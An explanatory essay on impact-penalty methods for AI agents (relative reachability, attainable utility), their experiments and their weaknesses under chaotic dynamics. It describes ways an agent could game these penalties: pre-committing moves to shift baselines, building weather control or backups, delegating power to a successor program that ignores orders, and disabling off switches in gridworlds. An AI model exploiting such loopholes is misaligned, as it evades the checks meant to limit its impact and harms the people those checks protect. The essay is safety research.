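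Now suppose the robot can block its own southward moves for 15 turns, with no other drawback. The soonest it could reach the red button is then turn 18, so its best score drops at once to 0.9¹⁸, or 0.15, for a penalty of about 0.33β. After that, walking east doesn't change how soon it could reach the red button, so the rest of the trip incurs no penalty. The robot never meant to go south and blocks the move only to change the comparison. The baselines that start from the beginning have the same weakness. A designer can remove the formal inconsistency by including the block in the description of the state, but the robot still gains from blocking itself.

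In a chaotic world, an agent could use the same method on the weather. Arbital imagines an AI that receives one task after another. In round one, it paints cars with tiny machines that also secretly build a weather-control system. The system doesn't reduce the disturbance from round one, but in round two the weather follows the same controlled course whether or not the AI acts, so its actions no longer incur a penalty for changing the weather.

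With a discount factor of 0.99 and a realised comparison, a weather-control system reduces the penalty by about 0.29β on every later action, so the agent eventually gains from having it, as in the data-centre example. Under the initial inaction baseline, the system has to bring the weather closer to the course it would have taken without the agent. When each action is compared with doing nothing at that moment, any course will do, as long as the agent's actions don't alter it. A probability comparison removes this incentive to control the weather.

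A designer could also stop the agent from considering penalties in later rounds, but this leaves open another loophole, which Arbital describes. In round one, the agent builds a backup that takes over whenever the agent fails to act. In round two, the backup would do nearly the same work if the agent did nothing, so the measured impact of the agent's own actions is almost zero, however large their effects. To prevent this, the agent would have to consider in round one how the backup will affect its comparisons in round two. But an agent that looks ahead this way can also see the advantage of controlling the weather.

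## Relative reachability: definition, experiments and behaviour under chaos

Relative reachability measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states. It looks promising for a chaotic world because an agent can change where every cloud goes without making anything people want harder to achieve. How well it works depends on what the designer counts as a state.

### From reachability to relative reachability

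Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. The maximum is over all policies, so R measures how reachable y is for an agent that does its best to get there. If γᵣ is 0.99 and the best policy reaches y in ten steps half the time and otherwise never does, R is 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.45. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. When γᵣ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

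Unreachability is the simplest measure that uses R:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. If the agent breaks one of a hundred vases, it can't get back to the baseline, so unreachability is 1. If it breaks all hundred, unreachability is still 1. After the first vase, the agent has no reason to be careful with the others, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called the "what the hell effect".

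Relative reachability takes every state into account, not just the baseline:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

S is the set of all states and |S| is the number of states. For each state y, we calculate how much less reachable y is from the agent's current state than from the baseline, and count zero if it is equally or more reachable.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a world with two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With γᵣ = 1, an agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so d is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the states, and d is 3/4.

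The same count for a hundred vases gives d = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ after k breakages, which is 0.5 for one vase and almost exactly 1 for all of them. So relative reachability distinguishes the two cases, but each broken vase adds only half as much as the one before. If walking around a vase loses 1 point, the agent protects the first vase when β is above 2, but the tenth only when β is above 1,024. Designers can avoid this by using the reachability of sets of states, an option Krakovna mentioned on AXRP. If the goals are "vase 1 is intact", "vase 2 is intact" and so on, each broken vase adds the same 1/100.

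Relative reachability compares states one by one, so it counts the options an agent loses and ignores those it gains. A penalty on drops in empowerment, a related measure of the agent's overall control over its future, could miss such losses. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes the sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase there instead. The vase would break at the end of the belt, but the agent's overall control might stay the same because the options it gained with the sushi offset those it lost with the vase.

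### The gridworld study

In a study from 2018, revised in 2019, Krakovna and colleagues tested these measures in small grids. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated long-run value for every action in every state and updates the estimates after each step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring randomly less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all after that. The researchers combined the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They also varied γᵣ and whether d counted only losses or changes in either direction.

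A score hidden from the agent was 1 if the agent behaved as the designers wanted and 0 if it did not. For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score.

Two of the grids were the sushi and vase conveyor belts. In the third, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and each move loses 1 point. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position.

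| Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | No interference with any baseline | Offsetting with the initial inaction baseline, unless γᵣ = 1 | Stuck in the corner with every baseline |
| Relative reachability | Interference with the starting-state baseline | Offsetting with the initial inaction baseline, unless γᵣ = 1 and only losses count | Still movable with every baseline |
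| Attainable utility | Interference with the starting-state baseline | Offsetting with the initial inaction baseline, but only some of the time if only losses count | Still movable with every baseline |

The box experiment shows most clearly why relative reachability is a better penalty than unreachability. Both routes make the starting position unreachable, so the unreachability penalty is 1 for each and the agent takes the shorter route, which pushes the box into a corner. The relative reachability penalty is higher for that route, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

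With the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty stayed at its maximum of 1 in the sushi grid and so had no effect, which is why unreachability seems to do better there than the other two measures. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to touch the sushi. On AXRP, Krakovna called the constant penalty an artifact of the grid. It is also a small case of saturation, caused by a single dish on one belt.

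The offsetting in the vase grid depends on γᵣ. By default the vase breaks, and once the agent has taken it off the belt, reaching a state where it is broken takes a few more steps. With γᵣ = 0.99 that delay counts as a small loss, which the agent can remove by putting the vase back on the belt. With γᵣ = 1 the delay doesn't count, so there is nothing to offset. If the penalty also counts gains, offsetting returns, because an intact vase gives the agent options it wouldn't have had by default. Krakovna has since become less enthusiastic about this test. In its first version, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off to collect the reward each time. The fix was to arrange the grid so that the agent can't catch up with a vase it has put back.

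Counting only losses has its own drawback. In another grid, the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches the goal. With the initial inaction baseline and only losses counted, relative reachability let the agent disable the switch, presumably because an agent that stays on loses no options. The agent left the switch alone when changes in either direction counted, but penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to make improvements.

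The study is a proof of concept, and none of its grids is chaotic. The agents had a perfect model of the no-op's effects. The researchers also used the hidden score to choose β, and a designer wouldn't have that score outside a test.

The most serious limitation for chaos is how the agents estimated reachability. They started by assuming that no state leads to any other. Whenever they saw one state follow another, they recorded that route as available from then on. This is correct in a deterministic grid but far too optimistic elsewhere. Suppose an agent runs the same cooling system through ten storms, and each storm hits a different coast. It would record that it can send a storm to any of the ten coasts it chooses.

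### Exact states almost never come back

Chaotic systems are aperiodic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so an exact state of the atmosphere almost never recurs. Relative reachability is therefore useless if the designer defines states too finely.

Suppose the designer records a logistic map to ten decimal places and the agent can't control it. There are ten billion states, and with γᵣ = 0.99 the reachability of a typical one is around 10⁻⁸. A nudge hardly changes that, so the average loss over all states is practically 0, as it is for a harmful action. If the designer divides by the number of states the agent could have reached from the baseline, instead of by the total number of states, the result is close to 1 for both actions, because the history after either one shares almost no exact states with the baseline. Either way, the measure is nearly the same for every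 action except the no-op, and changing β only rescales it.

By contrast, a nudge has little effect on the reachability of a broad set of states. The map keeps returning to values below 0.1, so the reachability of "x is below 0.1" is roughly 0.9 with or without a nudge. If the agent instead permanently fixes the map at 0.75, that reachability falls to 0. The same holds for "a vase is intact", regardless of the weather.

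Krakovna and colleagues also describe a version that gives partial credit for getting close to a state. It replaces arrival at y with a similarity, e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between y and the state the agent is in. This helps in large worlds where no exact state is likely to recur, but someone has to choose how to measure distance. If δ adds up differences in the positions of air molecules, every reachable state is about equally far from y.

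On AXRP, Krakovna said that the description of states should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. It should distinguish a green vase from a red one if somebody prefers green, but not two arrangements of the molecules inside the vase. She hoped that an agent trained as a household assistant would learn such features anyway, and that designers could take them from the higher layers of its neural network, but she hadn't tried this.

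### Ten goals for ten coasts

In the ten-coast example, suppose the broad goals are "coast 1 is unharmed" to "coast 10 is unharmed", γᵣ is 1, and the agent can't influence the storm after its first action. The storm hits one coast at random, so each goal has a reachability of 0.9.

If the agent cools a data centre and unpredictably changes the storm's path, each goal still has a reachability of 0.9, so the penalty is 0. If it aims the storm at coast 3, the reachability of "coast 3 is unharmed" falls from 0.9 to 0, and the other nine rise from 0.9 to 1. Only the loss counts, so d is 0.9/10 = 0.09. If gains could cancel losses, the nine gains of 0.1 would cancel the loss of 0.9, and the penalty for the attack would be 0.

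The penalty for harmless cooling depends on what the agent knows. It is 0 because R is an expected value, which the agent calculates for each world before comparing the two. But if the state s includes the exact motion of the air, s determines the storm's path, and each goal's reachability is either 0 or 1. Cooling moves the storm to a different coast with probability 0.9, which changes the reachability of one goal in ten from 1 to 0. If the agent averages these losses after comparing the worlds, harmless cooling has a penalty of 0.09, the same as the attack. Relative reachability therefore compares probabilities only if the state leaves out the details that determine where the storm goes.

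Averaging over time also removes some kinds of noise. Krakovna and colleagues average each inaction rollout before comparing the two. If a goal's reachability fluctuates like the value of a logistic map, this reduces the noise penalty at a discount factor of 0.99 from about 0.29 to about 0.02, even if changes in either direction count, because the fluctuations largely cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove the difference when a single storm does permanent damage, for example if a town is lost on coast 2 in one rollout and on coast 7 in the other.

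The penalty can also be zero for a disaster, depending on which goals are chosen. Suppose the agent changes the climate so that nine times in ten no storm comes, and one time in ten storms hit all ten coasts together. Each coast is still unharmed with probability 0.9, so the penalty is 0. With an eleventh goal, "at least nine coasts are unharmed", the penalty would be 0.1/11, or about 0.009, because that goal's reachability falls from 1 to 0.9. This is still only a tenth of the penalty for aiming one storm. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently and learning the weights from people, which would let a designer make this goal count for more.

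An agent that can go on steering the storm needs a different calculation, because steering is itself a way to reach states.

### Future tasks and interference

Relative reachability began as an intuition about what an impact measure should do. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a similar measure from a reason for caring about side effects. A broken vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. So the agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks in the same environment:

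r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that task's goal from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, which treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the next goal.

An agent with this reward would take sushi away from a diner, since a future task might involve sushi. Under the paper's definition, an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more extra reward than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

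The simplest example has two states. If the agent does nothing, the world moves permanently from state 0 to state 1, but the agent can hold it in state 0. Holding it there earns more whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless the goal in state 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as the goal in state 0.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that starts each future task from the baseline state. The real agent gets credit only once both have reached the goal:

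Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps the two agents need. If the sushi would have been eaten by default, the reference agent can't complete a task that needs it, and the real agent gains nothing by saving it. In a deterministic world, this value is the smaller of the two reachabilities, which equals

R(s′; g) − max(R(s′; g) − R(s; g), 0)

for a goal g. The second term is the loss that relative reachability counts. The first depends only on the baseline state, which the agent can't affect under the initial inaction baseline, so the two methods give the same incentives. The paper proves that doing nothing is then optimal when there is no task. Under the stepwise baseline the agent's earlier actions do affect s′, and it could raise the first term by saving the sushi.

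Agents using exact versions of the method avoided side effects in the vase and box grids and in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. They interfered with the sushi in every episode without the reference agent and in none with it. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent that estimated the values with a neural network caused about 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. In the sushi grid, adding the reference agent reduced the neural network agent's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The neural network agents learned what the no-op does from their own experience, with results similar to those from a perfect model.

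The 2026 paper *Small agents should know what their tools do* still cites relative reachability as a way to penalize an agent for making states unreachable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on attainable utility instead.

The proof about interference covers only deterministic worlds, and the example of the ten coasts shows how its result can fail when chance is involved. The formula for Vᵢ treats chance events as independent for the two agents, so each faces a separate storm. If the real agent does nothing, both find coast 3 unharmed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it prevents its storm, that probability rises to 0.9, so it has an incentive to interfere.

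Krakovna and colleagues suggest refining the definition so that doing nothing must be optimal for each random seed separately. The table shows the results of both versions for the ten goals, with γ = 1 and without the factors β and D. A higher future-task value is better for the agent, while a higher relative reachability is worse.

| Agent's action | Relative reachability, from probabilities | Future-task value, separate luck | Future-task value, shared seed |
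|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Harmless cooling | 0 | 0.81 | about 0.81 |
| Aiming the storm at coast 3 | 0.09 | 0.81 | about 0.81 |
| Preventing the storm | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a shared seed, preventing the storm is no better than doing nothing, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. But a shared seed doesn't help once the agent has disturbed the weather, so harmless cooling gets the same value as an attack. Cooling and attack also get the same value with separate seeds, because aiming the storm at one coast lowers the total risk to the other nine by as much as it raises the risk to that one. Only relative reachability, calculated from probabilities, distinguishes them.

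Daniel Filan raised a related doubt with Krakovna on AXRP. The definition of interference specifies which policy should be best when the agent has no task, but it doesn't rank the others. Once the agent has a task, it will choose one of those other policies, so their ranking determines how it does the task. Krakovna agreed that this was a gap and had no good answer. She regarded the definition as the best precise version she had found so far.

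## Attainable utility: definition, experiments and behaviour under chaos

Relative reachability counts the states an agent can still reach, so it works badly when the designer describes states too finely. Attainable utility preservation instead uses a set of auxiliary goals that the designer gives the agent. The penalty depends on how much each action changes the agent's best possible score on these goals. The agent keeps track of these scores but doesn't pursue the goals.

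Turner and colleagues, who introduced the method, wanted to protect the goal that the designers had in mind but failed to write down. If a factory robot smashes expensive machines because of a badly written reward, correcting the reward afterwards is too late. But smashing the machines also makes many other goals harder to achieve. Penalising changes in the robot's ability to achieve those other goals may therefore protect the intended one, even if the penalty doesn't include that goal.

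### The penalty and its scaling

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best expected discounted score on auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then does its best for that goal. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Because the comparison is with the no-op at the same moment, this is the stepwise inaction baseline. The size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide by the total score available after the no-op, SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). The agent's reward at each step is then

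r(s, a) − β · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals. One gives a point for every step on which a vase is intact, and the other gives a point for every step the robot spends on its charger, which is five moves away. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point on every step is worth 10. After a no-op, the best scores are 10 for the vase and 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90 for the charger. A harmless step toward the charger raises the charger score to 6.56, so the scaled penalty is 0.66/15.9, or about 0.04. If the same step also breaks the vase, the scaled penalty is about 0.67.

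With a discount factor of 0.99, these figures become 0.005 and 0.52, so the vase stands out far more clearly from ordinary movement. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. Low discount factors led to large penalties for moving around, and the best discount factor in one grid was about 0.996.

The scaling also limits β. If the agent's action ends the episode, it can no longer score on any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals SCALE and the ratio is 1. If finishing the task earns 1 point, the agent is left with 1 − β after the penalty, so it never finishes if β is above 1.

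The formula can understate delayed effects, because Qᵢ measures how well the agent could do if it started working on goal i at the next step. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off, and one auxiliary goal is to stay on. If the agent disables the switch now, its best possible score on that goal hardly changes, since it could also have done so a step later. In an example by Turner and colleagues, the penalty is 1 when it should be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with a discount factor γ of 0.996. Inaction rollouts correct this by comparing the best possible scores after several no-ops, when the agent is still on in one future and off in the other.

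### Why unpredictable changes can cancel

Each Q is an average over everything that might happen, so gains and losses that the agent can't predict may cancel before the absolute value turns them into penalties.

In the ten-coast example, with the same goals and assumptions as for relative reachability, harmless cooling leaves the best expected score on every goal at 0.9, so the penalty is 0. If the agent aims the storm at coast 3, that coast's score falls by 0.9 and the other nine rise by 0.1 each. The absolute changes add up to 1.8, or 0.18 per goal. Relative reachability gave half as much because it counts only losses.

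Because the penalty counts gains, it also discourages the agent from helping. If the agent prevents the storm, all ten scores rise by 0.1, which gives a penalty of 0.10 per goal. Any β low enough for the agent to prevent a storm in return for 10 points of reward would also be low enough for it to aim a storm at a coast in return for 18 points.

The penalty for cooling stays at 0 only if the agent can't forecast the storm. Suppose the agent can name the coast the storm will most likely hit, both with and without the cooling, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine. Suppose also that the cooling changes the most likely coast nine times in ten, and that an attack on coast 3 is made regardless of the forecast. The average penalties per goal are then as follows.

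| Probability of the most likely coast | Harmless cooling | Aiming the storm at coast 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no forecasting skill) | 0 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A perfect forecaster again compares realised outcomes. Attainable utility therefore resists chaos for the same reason as a probability comparison, and only to the same extent.

Reversibility does not limit the penalty in a chaotic world. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, its best score on any goal differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), for rewards between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.97 and three steps, the limit is about 2.9 out of a possible 33.3. This is why the method gives only a small penalty for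 moving a crate that the agent can push back. In a chaotic world the agent can never return to the exact earlier state, so the limit rises to 33.3 and rules nothing out. The actual penalty may still be small, but only because of the averaging.

### Goals that reward arrangements of air molecules

The ten goals above concern things people care about. Turner and colleagues mostly used random goals, because they wanted a method that needs no information about human values. Krakovna objected that in the real world, random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

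Averaging over things the agent can't control could hide the effect of breaking a vase. Suppose the air has n equally likely arrangements that the agent can't control, and a random goal gives every combination of air and vase its own reward between 0 and 1. The expected reward with the vase intact is the average of n random numbers, and the expected reward with the vase broken is the average of n others. The two differ by about 0.33 on average with one arrangement, but by only about 0.0003 with a million.

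The penalty for breaking the vase has almost disappeared. This is the opposite of saturation, but it has the same effect on the agent's choices. If the agent could control the air instead, it could find an arrangement worth nearly 1 with or without the vase, so the penalty would also be tiny. A designer could raise β a thousandfold to compensate, but the agent would then need to estimate its scores to within about a ten-thousandth, or errors would outweigh the penalty.

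Turner replied that the version meant for the real world scores the agent's observations, not states of the world, so the positions of molecules would make no difference on their own. This excludes whatever the agent's sensors can't detect, but not everything chaotic. A camera pointed out of a window records clouds, and a random goal defined on its pixels would reward particular clouds.

Turner also suspects that it hardly matters which goals are used, because power is useful for almost any goal. An agent that gains money, computers or control over people can do better on nearly everything, including goals that make no sense to us, and an agent that has been switched off can do nothing. If so, the method would detect a large gain in power even with strange goals. But a robot that breaks a vase gains no power, so the argument supports using the method to prevent takeovers much more than to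 prevent household damage.

### Harm that leaves the agent's abilities alone

The penalty measures changes in what the agent could do, so it misses harms that leave those abilities unchanged. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that don't appear in its auxiliary scores. A warehouse robot with goals about shelves and boxes could flood a coast on another continent and still stack boxes as well as before. In a chaotic world, an agent that can forecast well has many ways to cause such a flood. Adding a goal about that coast would solve the problem, but somebody would have to think of adding it.

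The agent can also avoid the penalty by giving power to another system. Suppose a robot could take over a factory, which would raise its best score on a typical auxiliary goal from 0.2 to 0.9. Instead, it writes a second program that takes over the factory and does the robot's task, but ignores the robot's orders. The robot's own best scores stay near 0.2, so the penalty stays near 0, even though the robot's program now controls the factory. Inaction rollouts don't detect this, because they also measure only the robot's abilities.

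This successor-agent loophole is smaller if the goals are about outcomes. For example, if the second program is going to send a storm to coast 3, the robot's best score on "coast 3 is unharmed" falls and the penalty rises. The loophole is largest for goals about the robot's own surroundings or observations, the same goals that avoid the trouble with air molecules.

A designer could require everything the agent builds to follow the same rules. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, requires any copy or sub-agent that an agent starts to inherit the original's values. This rule depends on recognising what counts as a sub-agent. An agent that persuades a person to do the work, or alters an existing program, hasn't started a new agent in the ordinary sense. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered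 with will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Five small grids

Turner and colleagues first tested the method in five grids. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person who paces back and forth, disabling an off switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to save a vase from the end of a conveyor belt without then putting it back. Each agent learned its scores on 30 random goals over 6,000 episodes. A hidden measure gave 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 for the side effect.

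| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Full method, with rollouts | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Without rollouts | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Initial inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
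| Counting only losses | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |

Relative reachability again failed the off-switch and vase tests when it used the initial inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so these results are little evidence on whether a penalty should measure changes in attainable scores or in reachable states.

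Random goals worked surprisingly well, and in the crate grid five were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. They also suggest that a designer can start with a high β and lower it until the agent does something useful. This approach is reasonable in these grids, where the harmless route has the lower penalty, but not when the penalty is saturated. The grids have only dozens of states and no chance events, so experiments in them can't test what happens under chaos.

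### How SafeLife scores side effects

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out that early work on side effects mostly used grids simple enough for an agent to keep a table of values. SafeLife, which is based on Conway's Game of Life, is much larger and less predictable. In the Game of Life, every square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live square with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other square is dead at the next step. These rules produce stable shapes, oscillating shapes, shapes that travel across the grid, and chaotic growth from tiny disturbances.

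The agent walks around this world adding and removing live cells. Its job is to build patterns in marked places or to clear away red cells. Green cells don't affect its reward, and the test is whether it leaves them alone. Some levels contain spawners, which keep creating yellow cells at random.

To score side effects, *SafeLife 1.0* lets the world run for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, and records how often each square holds each type of cell. It does the same for a copy of the level in which the agent never acted. The score is the smallest total change needed to turn one map of frequencies into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, moving it five squares counts as about 0.76, and adding or removing a cell counts as 1.

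This is a probability comparison that uses time in place of repeated trials. It relies on steady long-run statistics like those of the logistic map. A chaotic yellow pattern soon grows back after the agent walks through it, and its frequencies hardly change, but a fragile green oscillator may be permanently destroyed. The scores are therefore very different, even though the immediate disturbance is similar.

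With 1,000 samples, two maps of the same random pattern still differ by about 10% of the number of randomly changing cells, and cutting this to 1% would take a hundred times as many samples. The score also treats each cell separately. If two cells that used to be alive at different times are now always alive together, the score doesn't change as long as each is alive as often as before. Similarly, a score of this kind wouldn't penalise an agent for making rare storms hit all ten coasts at once if each coast was still hit as often as before.

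*SafeLife 1.0* also reports results for agents trained with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels where the agent had to remove cells and spawners were present, a moderate penalty raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, where 1 is roughly the maximum. The agents were destroying the new cells to return the level to its initial state, an experimental case of the incentive to prevent change. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, even a small penalty cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

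### Attainable utility in SafeLife

In their 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues used a single learned auxiliary goal, because the agent would have needed far too much experience to learn its scores on random goals defined on the whole grid. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could do on this goal, then trained on the real task with the penalty while β rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

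On four tasks, they compared it with agents trained without a penalty by two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, and with an agent penalised for changes from the starting state. A further version replaced the compressed number with a random combination of image pixels. The table compares attainable utility with PPO, which also trained the penalised agents.

| Task | Reward relative to PPO | Side effects relative to PPO | Penalty on change from the start |
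|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

In the three tasks without spawners, nothing in the level changes until the agent disturbs it, so penalizing any change from the starting state works quite well. With spawners, an agent penalized this way wandered erratically and usually achieved nothing, while attainable utility had one of its best results. The version with random pixels also did well with spawners, causing about half of PPO's side effects, but it helped little elsewhere.

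The spawner result is the best experimental evidence that attainable utility can cope with noise. The method probably coped because the network learned average scores from many random events, so unpredictable yellow cells had little effect on the comparison. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and the results varied a good deal between sets of levels. The side-effect score also covered only green cells, so it didn't measure the agents' effects on the chaotic patterns.

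It's also unclear why one goal was enough. Adding goals reduced side effects in the small grids, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who suspect that the penalty also happened to guide the agent toward its task, because agents with the penalty sometimes learned faster than agents without it.

### Can a penalty be value-free, safe and useful?

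In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah listed three things people want from an impact penalty. It should be objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values; safe, meaning that it prevents every catastrophe; and useful, meaning that the AI can still do useful work. Shah thought that meeting all three at once would be hard, and that research had concentrated on objectivity and safety without addressing their effect on usefulness.

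Turner defends attainable utility partly by arguing that impact can be measured objectively. Relative reachability needs a description of the world and a judgement about which differences between states matter. Turner argues that those judgements are unnecessary if impact means a change in what an agent can achieve. Krakovna doubted that any penalty could be both useful and truly value-free, and suggested choosing goals that reward a broad sample of things people care about.

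The SafeLife results fit Shah's view fairly well. The auxiliary goal contained no information about human values and the agents did useful work, but between 28% and 75% of the side effects remained. No setting eliminated side effects while keeping the agent useful. When Turner and colleagues raised the final β to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

Another critic, in a debate with Turner, worried about counting gains as well as losses. If an earthquake would stop people from interfering with the agent, then warning them changes the agent's abilities about as much as causing the earthquake would, so a penalty that allows the warning may also allow the earthquake. Turner answered that saving people from disasters is a high-impact job and shouldn't go to a low-impact agent, which would be better used as a technical adviser. That position is coherent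 but gives up some usefulness. A third participant noted that if the method prevents only catastrophes, it isn't safe for ordinary jobs such as designing a better product, where smaller harms matter too.

Krakovna eases the trade-off by giving up objectivity. A designer has good reason to do the same in a chaotic world, because goals about vases and coasts remain meaningful after the agent averages over the weather, while random goals about fine detail become nearly meaningless.

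### Recent versions

Nayebi uses attainable utility as one of five values for a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown. In order of priority, the agent defers to people, keeps its off switch working, tells the truth, has little impact and does its task. The impact penalty is

(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|

where k is the number of auxiliary functions uᵢ, S is the state of the world, and b and b′ are the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. This formula also takes the expectations before subtracting. But Nayebi assumes that the no-op leaves the world exactly as it is. A storm that was coming anyway therefore counts as a change, much as it would under the starting-state baseline.

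The strict priorities cause a further problem under chaos. Nayebi's proof requires the weight on low impact to exceed the weight on the task by a factor of 2B/c, where B is the largest possible task reward and c is the smallest nonzero penalty. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, the factor is 200. An agent that predicts in fine detail might find that every useful action shifts some expectation by a millionth, and would then choose the least disturbing action however little it achieved. Nayebi reports no experiments.

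*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the auxiliary goals with judges, which can be small language models. Each judge scores the proposed action and a cautious default action, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two scores. This removes the need to learn the best achievable score on every goal. It also helps with butterfly effects, since a language model's score for air conditioning should not depend on whether it moves a distant storm. The judges supply a human description of the world, so the method is no longer value-free.

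The designer also chooses an acceptable rate of harm, and β rises after each harmful action and falls slowly after each harmless one. In a text adventure game with labels for unethical acts, an unrestrained agent had an avoidable violation rate of 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. The method also stayed close to its targets in a test where weaker models reviewed a stronger model's code.

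A further experiment compared the adjustable agent with attainable utility at a fixed β, in a grid where animals were common in summer and scarce in winter. Both agents did harm on about 23% of steps, but the adjustable agent earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one. In one winter run the adjustable agent did more harm (55, compared with 19) because it became less cautious when animals were scarce.

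The guarantee covers only the long-run rate of harm, and it assumes that the default action is harmless and that someone observes each harm. Neither adjusting β nor guaranteeing a rate can fix a saturated penalty. In the data-centre example, normal cooling and the ice age had the same penalty, so the agent did nothing when β was above 12 and caused an ice age when it was below. With a target of 5%, β would stay near 12, and the agent would meet the target by causing an ice age about one time in twenty and doing nothing the rest of the time, without ever choosing normal cooling.

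Other recent work measures side effects without training agents on a penalty. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether agents complete their tasks by interfering with other useful work on the same computer, and cites attainable utility as background. *Task Success Is Not Enough* replays an agent's recorded actions to check which changes it made. Software can be replayed exactly, so these benchmarks can compare individual outcomes without the noise that makes such comparisons useless for the weather.

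## Foreseeable harm, unknown victims and close calls

A penalty that averages over everything the agent can't predict no longer counts butterfly effects. Arbital raises the concern that this confuses the agent's knowledge with the world itself, and that it might let an agent poison the environment as long as it didn't know whom the poison would hurt. Whether the penalty would allow this depends on what the designer means by a foreseeable effect.

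### What makes an effect foreseeable

In everyday use, an effect is foreseeable if someone could have predicted it with reasonable confidence. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, widens this for decisions under uncertainty. Foreseeable effects then include anything that an act makes more or less likely in a definite way, even if it stays very unlikely. In symbols, the foreseeable effect of an action a on a quantity Y is

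Δ(Y) = E[Y | a, I] − E[Y | no-op, I]

where I is the information behind the prediction. If Y is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, Δ is the change in the event's probability.

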